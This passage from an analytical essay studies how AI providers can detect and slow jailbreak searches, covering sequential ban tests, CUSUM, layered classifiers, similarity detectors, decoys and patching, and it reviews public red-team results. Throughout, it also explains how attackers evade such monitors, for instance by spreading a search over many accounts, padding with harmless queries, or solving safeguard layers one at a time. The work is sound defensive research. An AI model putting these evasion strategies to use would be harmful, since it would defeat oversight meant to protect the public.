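This threshold keeps the chance of banning an ordinary user at or below one in a million, however long that user stays. An ordinary user's ratio does not rise on average, because 0.001 × 500 + 0.999 × 0.5005 = 1. The limit holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching $1 million. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses this result, called Ville's inequality, to detect secret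 cooperation between AI systems.

The average time to a ban is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the KL divergence between the attacker's flags and an ordinary user's. With natural logarithms, this gives 13.8/2.76, or about five interactions. The exact average is slightly over six, because two flags raise the ratio to at most 250,000, so a ban requires at least three.

Suppose the service flags only 0.2% of the attacker's interactions. Each flag then only doubles the ratio, and each unflagged interaction lowers it by 0.1%. The KL divergence falls to 0.000387, so a ban takes about 35,700 interactions. About 71 of these are flagged, compared with about 36 for an ordinary user over the same number. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) notes that the sequential probability ratio test minimises the expected number of observations, so no other test with the same error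 rates would be faster on average.

The table applies both cases to a hypothetical search that needs 100,000 flagged replies.

| | Service flags 50% of the attacker's interactions | Service flags 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions before a ban | 5 | 35,700 |
| Flags before a ban | 2.5 | 71 |
| Accounts needed | 40,000 | 1,400 |
| Total interactions | 200,000 | 50 million |

Waiting for the third flag would lower the 40,000 to about 32,000. The figures in the right-hand column could also be too low. If the attacker's flag rate is only 0.2% because most of the traffic is harmless padding, half of the flags are on the padding. A search that needs 100,000 flags on real attempts would then take twice as many accounts and interactions.

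The quiet search needs 38,600 fewer accounts than the other but 49.8 million more interactions, so it is cheaper if an account costs more than about 1,290 times as much as an interaction. At one cent per interaction, the two searches cost the same, roughly half a million dollars each, when an account costs about $13. If a developer makes accounts harder to get, attackers have more reason to search quietly.

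### False bans

A one-in-a-million chance of a false ban still means up to 100 false bans on a service with 100 million users. If the service also has 100 attackers and catches them all, half of the accounts it bans could belong to innocent people.

The guarantee also requires the 0.1% rate to hold for each ordinary user, not just on average. A nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger flags in 0.2% of interactions, and a test designed to catch the quiet attacker would eventually ban her too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves a similar guarantee without assuming that interactions are independent, but the chance of a flag must stay at or below a stated rate throughout honest use. The developer therefore has to set that rate high enough to cover the honest user who triggers the most flags. If it is 5%, banning an attacker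 with a 50% flag rate takes about 17 interactions instead of five, and the test cannot distinguish attackers who stay at or below 5% from honest users.

The alarm in that paper tests for many possible attack rates at once, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right one. Until it sounds, the number of flagged events beyond the normal amount can grow only about as fast as the square root of the monitoring period. An attacker who wants to cause twice as many extra flags without setting off the alarm therefore needs about four times as long.

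A good record can protect an attacker in the simple version of the test. After 1,000 ordinary interactions, the ratio is so low that someone who then starts triggering flags half the time could continue for about 250 interactions before a ban. The usual remedy, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), doesn't let the ratio fall below 1. But this gives ordinary users another chance of a false ban at every interaction. With the same threshold, someone with 10,000 ordinary interactions has about a 0.03% chance of a ban, or nearly 30,000 false bans among 100 million such users. Raising the threshold to ten billion would cut the number of false bans to about ten. Catching the attacker with the 50% flag rate would then take about eight interactions instead of five, but catching the quiet attacker would take nearly 60,000.

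*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single conversation by adding up a risk score for each message. It cites a proof that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate, but that proof assumes exact likelihood ratios. *SafeDream* instead subtracts the average score of harmless conversations from each message's score, so the total for a harmless conversation doesn't tend to fall and can rise slowly by chance. This matters little over ten messages, but could cause false alarms in a very long conversation.

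Adding up scores helps only if attackers score higher than ordinary users. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor of this kind raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15% of those that didn't.

Measures of detection speed can also mislead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports the average share of a conversation that passes before a correct alarm. This average leaves out attacks the monitor misses, so a monitor that caught only the most obvious attacks could look fast.

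### New accounts and stored histories

Attackers who piece together permissible replies, as in the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, may trigger few flags on any single prompt. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a longer history of prompts would expose them. Its monitor kept up to 30 of each simulated user's most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and a language model judged them together. The simulated ordinary users also asked about sensitive science, which made the test harder than separating attackers from the general public.

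Brown and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random attacker a higher score than a random ordinary user. The history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a model with 70 billion parameters, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller classifier trained on this kind of attack. An AUC of 0.86 is useful for choosing which accounts a person should review, but it is far too low for automatic bans on a large service, since a random ordinary user scores higher than a random attacker 14% of the time. They also found that diluting harmful prompts with harmless ones still raised the false-positive rate considerably.

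A monitor that watches the whole search has to trace all of a user's prompts to one person. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers also look for coordinated activity across accounts. It adds that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of sending queries through third-party services to avoid detection. A developer could instead compare each prompt with everyone's recent prompts, so that an attacker could not hide earlier attempts by switching accounts. But many honest users ask similar questions, and the developer would have to search through strangers' conversations.

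How much privacy users lose depends on the method. A sequential test needs only one number per account, and the developer can delete the conversations behind it. Comparing prompts requires some record of their content. The method that Chen and colleagues proposed for images stores a compressed description of each image rather than the image, partly for privacy. They estimated that keeping 100 hours of history for the heaviest possible user would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost 14 cents a month. Storage is therefore cheap, and keeping only a short history helps patient attackers. The quiet attacker in the earlier example would take nearly a year to catch at 100 interactions a day, so a service that erased its scores every month would almost never catch them.

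### Hiding scores and reasoning

A developer can also make the search longer, for example by showing less in each reply. This slows the attacker and gives the monitor more to examine. Libon and colleagues report that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities, which were once widely available, because people could use them to extract information about the models. OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic has also removed an option that let users write the opening words of the model's reply, though DeepSeek still offers it.

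In the earlier example, an attacker who can't see a token's probability needs about 100 replies, instead of one, to estimate it. If each reply is equally likely to trigger a flag, the attacker triggers about 100 times as many flags.

Hiding token probabilities and full reasoning also makes a model less useful to honest users. Programmers use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is, and the reasoning helps people find mistakes in an answer. A summary of the reasoning keeps part of that benefit, but it may also keep part of the information that helps an attacker.

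### Random errors

A filter can blur its feedback by sometimes reversing its decisions at random, so that an attacker can't tell exactly where its boundary lies. Small amounts of noise achieve little, however. If a filter reverses 1% of its decisions, the answer to a question with even odds still carries 0.92 bits instead of one, and the filter now lets through 1% of the prompts it should block. Someone who keeps resending a blocked prompt has a 50% chance of getting it through within 69 tries, as in the earlier example of a 1% success rate.

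Halving the information to half a bit requires an error rate of 11%. A blocked prompt would then have a 50% chance of getting through within six tries, and honest users would have 11% of their permitted requests refused. The developer could instead refuse some permitted prompts and never pass a blocked one, but halving the information this way means refusing about 30% of the permitted prompts near the boundary.

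If the filter made its random choice once for each prompt and reused it, an attacker could not get a new choice by resending the same prompt, though a slight rewording would produce one. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, and Feng and colleagues note that even a fixed prompt can succeed if an attacker collects enough replies.

A defence called SmoothLLM tries to stop harmful prompts from getting through by luck. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and bases its final output on the model's replies to all of them. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, compared it with other defences on three models. SmoothLLM reduced the average success rate of automated attacks by 11 to 22 percentage points, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard. But it also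 made answers to harmless questions worse. On GPT-4o mini, perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model finds a good reference answer, rose from 6.8 to 9.2.

### Several layers

Suppose a service has two layers of safeguards, and a random prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each. If the layers fail independently, a random search takes about a million attempts on average to get past both. But if the attacker can find a way past the first layer, keep it, and then work on the second, the search takes about 1,000 attempts per layer, or 2,000 in total. With three such layers, the random search takes about a billion attempts, and the layer-by-layer search takes about 3,000.

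The attacker can solve the layers separately only if they can tell from the replies which layer stopped a prompt, and if whatever gets past one layer keeps working while they change the rest of the prompt. Developers have some control over the first condition. If a service returned the same refusal after the same delay whichever layer acted, the attacker would have to search for both solutions at once. Anthropic's notice to Fable 5 users distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, so it may help an attacker tell the two apart.

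Independence is a strong assumption as well. If a tenth of the prompts that pass the first layer also pass the second, the joint search takes 10,000 attempts instead of a million. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may well share blind spots. A developer can measure this overlap by checking how often prompts that pass one layer also pass the other, which is more informative than testing each layer separately.

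Each layer also refuses some permitted prompts and requires more computation. Two layers that each refuse 0.1% of permitted prompts will together refuse about 0.2% if they rarely refuse the same ones.

### Detecting related prompts

Defenders can also detect a search by the similarity of its queries. Chen and colleagues studied attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker makes a long series of small changes to one picture. Their detector compares each new image with the 50 most similar images from the same account and raises an alarm if they are too alike on average. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images and assumed that the attacker would lose an account with every alarm.

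One standard attack triggered an average of 288 detections before it produced a misclassified image, and another triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one detection every 51 queries, so the detector reacted almost as soon as it had 50 earlier images for comparison. The most effective attack designed to avoid the detector succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. To keep a single account, an attacker could wait for old images to drop out of the history, but with a 100-hour history the waiting would take over a year. If the history held the last 10,000 images instead, the attacker could fill it with irrelevant ones, at a cost of about $1,500, compared with $20 to attack an unprotected service.

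The 0.1% false-positive rate is too high for immediate bans. If errors were independent, an ordinary user who submitted 1,000 images would have about a 63% chance of at least one false detection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. A developer could also apply a sequential test to the detections instead of banning a user after the first one.

The timing of bans shows attackers which images the detector classifies as similar. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker can learn about 5.6 bits from each banned account, using about 68 queries. If the service delays each ban until the account's query total reaches the next power of two, the attacker learns at most 4.4 bits. But the delay also allows more queries from each account, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts.

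Later work cast doubt on this approach. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) raised attackers' success rates against four such defences from almost 0% to almost 100% by learning from the defences' reactions.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to prove a general limit. In their simplest model, an image is a list of d numbers, and the detector rounds each of them to the nearest whole number. It flags an image if the rounded list matches an earlier one. The attacker varies an image by adding random noise with standard deviation β to each number. If the false-positive rate is f, the theorem states that the detection rate is at most

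1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1−f),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The bound is true but much weaker than it should be. The term raised to the power d is the chance that the noise changes every number by more than 0.5, although changing one is enough to avoid a match. Correcting this gives

1 − (1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d) × (1−f).

For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers and β = 0.2, the published bound allows a detection rate of nearly 100%, but the corrected bound allows hardly more than f. In this model, the detector would therefore flag the attacker about as rarely as it flags ordinary users. Hooda and colleagues' experiments with two real detectors are consistent with this. The more the attacker's queries varied, the more false positives the detector produced when set to catch the same share of them.

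Jailbreak searches may be harder to detect by similarity than the image attacks, which had to end close to a particular picture, because a jailbreak can have almost any wording. The queries in a search do share a prohibited subject, so a detector that compared meanings might link them, but it would also link honest users who share an interest. A record of earlier queries doesn't help against someone who arrives with a jailbreak found elsewhere.

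### Decoy answers

A service could give a suspected attacker a decoy, a plausible but useless answer, instead of refusing. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 produces real prohibited help, and the service returns a decoy for 1% of the others. The attacker receives about 100 decoys for every real answer and has to work out which answers are real.

Decoy answers slow the search more when each answer takes longer to check. Someone seeking code to break into a computer may be able to test each answer in seconds, so 100 decoys would add little time. If a check takes weeks of laboratory work, testing the decoys could take longer than all the attempts combined. An expert may recognise a false answer without an experiment, so decoys would mainly hinder novices.

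Deliberately giving false answers to suspected attackers is risky for honest users whom the service wrongly suspects. They can respond to a refusal by rewording the request or looking elsewhere, but they may act on a false answer about drugs or chemicals. People who know that a service sometimes gives false answers on purpose also have less reason to trust its true ones.

Developers already use something similar against distillation, in which competitors train cheaper copies of a model on its replies. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's service silently added fabricated tool definitions to sessions of its coding assistant. They also studied a method that distorts a model's replies to make them less useful for training. Settings that reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% also reduced the original's by 20%, and a simple clean-up of the collected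 replies raised the copy's accuracy significantly.

### Defences that learn during the search

An attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal assumes that the target stays roughly the same. Kaneko and colleagues tested a defence that keeps changing. A small language model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the main model. This rewriter learns beforehand to reword harmless prompts so that they get good answers and harmful ones so that they get refusals. During use, whenever the main model's reply contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that the main model is more likely to refuse similar prompts. Because an attacker's prompts tend to resemble one another, the system also weakens adjustments that repeat earlier ones, which keeps it from adapting too narrowly.

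The table gives attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, averaged over four automated attack methods for GPT-4o mini and five for each of the other models.

| Target model | No defence | Rewriting without learning during use | Rewriting with learning during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 94% | 55% | 32% |

Learning during use therefore reduced attack success well below its level with the fixed rewriter. Answers to harmless questions were only slightly worse than with the fixed rewriter (perplexity rose from 5.7 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini) and still better than with no defence.

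The experiment doesn't show how much longer a determined search would take, because each attack had a limit. Two of the methods stopped after 20 rounds and 40 prompts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the improvement from learning during use would mean that attackers needed 1.7 to 2 times as many attempts.

About a third of the test prompts were harmful, so the system saw far more examples of attacks than it would in an ordinary service. The system learns from refusals, so it learns nothing from a successful jailbreak, which produces none. It also counts a harmless prompt as harmful when the model wrongly refuses it, which could make that mistake more common. Someone could exploit this by deliberately provoking refusals on a harmless subject.

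### When a patch resets the search

Developers can also patch their safeguards by retraining them on newly discovered jailbreaks, as in Clymer and colleagues' example. The effect on an attacker who is still searching depends on how much the attacker has learned and how much of it the patch makes obsolete.

Suppose that one of 2^20 equally likely prompts works, and that an attacker can try 10,000 a day but learns only that a prompt failed. Without patches, the attacker would need 95 days for a 90% chance of success. If a daily patch moves the weakness to a new random place, the chance is just under 1% each day, and reaching 90% takes about 241 days. The patches make the search only about two and a half times as long, because the attacker had learned little that a patch could make useless.

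Another attacker might gain one bit from each reply but be limited to ten attempts a day. Without patches, the bounds allow this attacker a 90% chance of success after 20 replies, or two days. If a daily patch erases everything the attacker has learned, each day's ten replies give at most a 2^10 × 2^−20 chance of success, or about one in 1,000. Reaching a 90% chance then takes at least 2,357 days, or more than six years. If the same attacker could make 20 attempts a day, the patches might offer no protection. A complete reset therefore works best against an attacker who depends on accumulated feedback and can't finish between patches, so patching and limits on attempts strengthen each other.

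Real patches are unlikely to erase everything an attacker has learned. Blocking one jailbreak leaves the attacker's other knowledge, such as which subjects trigger a classifier or which style of request the model tends to accept. In the example with ten attempts a day, if each patch erased only five of the ten bits gained that day, the attacker could have all 20 bits by the end of the third day. Retraining may also preserve old weaknesses, as it apparently did in the study by Ziegler and colleagues. To estimate how much survives, a developer can let a red team search one version of the safeguards and then patch it. The developer can then measure whether that team gets past the new version faster than a team starting from nothing.

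Patching a jailbreak after it succeeds does little to stop the person who found it. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker could get answers to fifty prohibited questions within minutes, long before a developer who patches daily would fix it. The patch mainly stops people who would have used the same jailbreak later, and only if the developer notices the jailbreak. A hurried patch may also block legitimate requests or create a new vulnerability that nobody has tested for.

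## What tests of deployed safeguards show about the disputed assumptions

The calculations so far depend on assumptions that can't be checked mathematically, such as how much a refusal reveals or how quickly a provider bans an account. Developers, a government institute and independent researchers have tested safeguards on real models, and their results bear on four disputed questions: whether failed attempts give attackers usable information, how much attackers know beforehand, whether a provider can link attempts to one attacker, and what counts as success.

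### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge over seven days, in more than 300,000 chats. They had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people succeeded, all on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline because that participant had to change the prompt for some questions and supply parts of one answer.

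Some of the conditions helped the attackers. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and fixed the flaws they found. But a determined group could have searched for much longer than a week.

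In an earlier test of a stricter prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, despite a reward of up to $15,000. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is nearly the same result as finding one in 3,700, so the two tests show little about how much protection the extra strictness provided.

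### Newer classifiers and newer models

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the previous generation of classifiers and three successors. Anthropic gave outside testers access to the protected models through its programming interface and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The testers looked for one jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of key points. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that passed on at least six questions counted as high-risk.

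| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions | Search time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

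The production system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks over an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But the counts are small. If the production system were no stronger than the previous generation, testers would still have found at most one of the two systems' 14 high-risk jailbreaks on it about 15% of the time, and all four universal jailbreaks on the older system about 37% of the time.

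The rules also changed between tests. For the two newest systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with their grading lists, paid more for universal jailbreaks and replaced four of the eight questions. The sample questions and higher rewards probably helped the testers, so the rates may understate the improvement.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures expert time instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers tests it ran in partnership with leading developers. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The institute counts a jailbreak as a success if it reliably extracts prohibited information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. On requests about biological misuse, jailbreaking one system took ten minutes of expert time, while jailbreaking another that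 came out six months later took more than seven hours.

The institute found much weaker protection elsewhere. Davies (2025), one of its researchers, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

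Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the institute and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

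In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to estimate how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, which implies that the cheapest jailbreak cost less than $140.

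### Hours, queries, dollars and flags

Nobody can convert these results into a common unit without knowing how each attacker worked. Participants in the public test averaged about 80 chats an hour. A script sending ten prompts a second would reach the same 300,000 chats in a little over eight hours, with hardly any human effort. But its prompts might be much worse than a person's, so the same number of queries may not represent the same amount of progress.

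Even two figures in hours may measure different things. The 3,700 hours in the public test include time spent by everyone who failed. The 27 hours for the previous generation of classifiers are the average time reported by successful testers only. Dividing one by the other would not show which system was stronger.

The dollar cost of a jailbreak could fall even if the safeguards stayed the same, because the model an attacker uses to write prompts might become cheaper. The number of flags depends on how suspicious a prompt must look before the classifier flags it, so a developer who lowers that threshold will record more flags from the same search. An evaluator would need to know how often the attacker's prompts trigger the classifier to convert a number of queries into a number of flags.

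A successful search gives an upper bound on the effort needed to break the system tested. If an expert with a certain kind of access finds a jailbreak in seven hours, then seven hours can be enough, though a single success may have been lucky. The search can't give a lower bound, because somebody with a better strategy might have needed ten minutes.

An unsuccessful search doesn't give a lower bound either. Testers in Anthropic's reward programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same caution applies to FAR.AI's $14,000 figure, the amount up to which its own attacks failed.

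### Usable information in failed attempts

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, that an attack got past two deployed systems using only replies that showed whether a classifier had flagged an interaction. The attack took 660,000 queries on one system and 800,000 on the other, using accounts exempt from bans.

This favours the view that replies matter, as did the leakage experiments by Kaneko and Baldwin. But it also suggests that real searches use replies very inefficiently. At one bit each, 660,000 replies could carry more than forty times the information needed to specify any 1,000-token prompt from the earlier example's 50,000-token vocabulary. The search was therefore far longer than the most optimistic logarithmic bounds would require.

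The query counts alone don't prove that the feedback was necessary. Under the bound Nq, a blind search of 660,000 prompts could have an even chance of success if q were at least 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody has published a measurement of q for these systems.

The timing of the successes in Anthropic's public test also suggests that participants were learning. If each day had been equally likely to produce a success, independently for each person, all four successes would have fallen on the last two days less than 1% of the time. However, participants had to clear eight levels, which takes time even without learning. Anthropic also announced its prizes only on the third day, and some people may have shared ideas.

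A controlled experiment could test whether a search learns from the safeguards' flags or succeeds by chance. The developer would run the same automated search many times on a frozen copy of the safeguards, giving it the true flags in half of the runs and random flags at the same average rate in the other half. In the runs with random flags, the developer would check separately whether any prompt had worked. If both groups needed about the same number of attempts, chance would be enough to explain the successes. If the runs with random flags needed ten times as many attempts, the true flags would have made this search ten times as efficient.

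### What attackers know beforehand

The institute's ten-minute jailbreak used a vulnerability that was already public, while for the seven-hour one the expert had to develop a new attack. Part of the difference in time is therefore due to what the expert knew at the start. The second system may also have been stronger, since it took a new attack to get past it, but the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

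Other results suggest that prior knowledge matters too. In the institute's tests, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, so an attacker who knew about those gaps would succeed on the first attempt. Attackers can also learn from other models, since CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks from small open models that worked on leading commercial ones. Results may depend on who searches, as they did in the Redwood study. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system may have known more than the testers in the reward programme, although they also had better tools.

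The evidence favours the view that structure and prior knowledge can matter more than the number of attempts. Luck alone does not easily explain a range from minutes to many hours, because the institute finds consistent differences between kinds of request. A safeguard built for biology may not cover a cyber request, and an attacker who knows this has no reason to search at random.

None of these tests reports q, though a developer could estimate it with little effort. Before seeing any replies, each tester would submit the prompt they thought most likely to work. The developer would then send every prompt to the system and count the successes. If none of 300 independent testers succeeded, the average first-attempt success rate would probably be below 1%. The best-informed testers might still have a much higher rate, so the developer would need to test them separately.

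To measure how much particular knowledge helps, the developer could randomly assign testers to study published jailbreaks, practise on an older version of the safeguards, or do neither. If practice raised the first-attempt success rate from 0.1% to 10%, it would be worth about 6.6 bits.

### Tying attempts to one attacker

The accounts used in the February 2026 searches could send hundreds of thousands of queries because nobody would ban them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* notes that the searches triggered a relatively large number of flags, and concludes that defenders need to monitor batches of interactions as well as individual ones. The flags support monitoring the whole search, but they don't show that doing so would have stopped an attacker with a supply of new accounts.

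Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of how easy such a search can be to detect. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. The production system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Suppose an attacker triggered a refusal 5% of the time and an ordinary user 0.05% of the time. With the one-in-a-million limit on false bans from the earlier calculation, a sequential test would ban the attacker after about 90 interactions on average. A search of 660,000 queries would then use up more than 7,000 accounts.

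Real attackers could be harder to catch. The count included only testers with a refusal rate of at least 5%, so it would have missed a careful tester who triggered fewer refusals. The 0.05% rate is an average over all users, and some honest researchers surely exceed it. The February 2026 searches also did not target the production system that these refusal rates come from.

The time experts need to find a jailbreak also matters more when a provider can link their attempts. If seven hours of work includes hundreds of refused prompts, the provider may close the account before the jailbreak works. Otherwise, seven hours is a short delay for someone planning a weapons project that lasts months.

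The evidence favours the defenders' view when an attacker searches through one account, because a long series of flags is easy to see. It leaves open whether the same holds for a search spread over many accounts. A provider could settle this for its own service by having a red team attack through ordinary accounts under normal enforcement, with a fixed budget for replacing banned accounts and without telling the monitoring staff when the test was happening. The test would measure how many accounts the team used per jailbreak and how many honest users the same rules banned.

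### What counts as success

All 339 participants (100%) whom Anthropic counted in its public test got at least one of the eight questions past the grader. Four (1.2%) passed all eight, and one (0.3%) did so with a universal jailbreak. The success rate for the same week of attacks therefore depends on how success is defined. The count may leave out people who passed none of the questions, because 339 is also the number who passed the first one.

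The tests focus on universal jailbreaks because Anthropic expects that a weapons project would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The software developer Simon Willison objected to this standard when the company published its first results in 2025, because he thought a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. The later high-risk category partly meets his objection, since it requires only six answers out of eight, but it still excludes a jailbreak that unlocks only the one answer an attacker lacks.

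A passing answer may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. The automated grader in their main tests measured how much relevant detail an answer contained, not whether the instructions would work. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns, about its own comparison of expert times, that a model's compliance doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

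Automated judging can distort the count further. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by judging every apparent success a second time, independently. The study tried 7,826 harmful requests on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts in total but fewer than 130 per request on average, so it is better suited to finding which subjects are weakly protected than to measuring how long a determined search would take.

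Cyber requests are especially hard to classify because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 under export controls after researchers reported a jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who wrote that the researchers had given the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* traces such disputes to different definitions of "jailbreak". Developers usually mean a complete and reliable bypass, while many researchers mean any method that produces restricted output, even if it only works occasionally.

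Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 perform similarly on cyber tests because Opus 4.8, the older model, answers Fable 5's blocked cyber requests. A useful answer may therefore have come only from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a cyber jailbreak by its discoverability, its breadth, its ease of use and what it adds to the tools an attacker already has. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but the same reply scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A success count based on this scale can therefore fall over time even if the safeguards stay the same.

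In July 2026, Quartz reported that Anthropic believed the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released the first version of a shared framework for cyber jailbreaks. Common ratings would make reports easier to compare, though evaluators would still have to state what access they had and how long they searched.

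The evidence favours critics who want developers to report partial successes, because these were far more common than universal ones. It doesn't show that partial successes are nearly as dangerous, but an experiment with a harmless laboratory task could test whether they are. The experimenters would treat some steps as prohibited and randomly assign novices to get help with none, a few or all of them. If help with a few steps improved the novices' results almost as much as help with all of them, counting only universal jailbreaks would miss much of the danger. If only the full set of answers helped, Anthropic would have a good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks.
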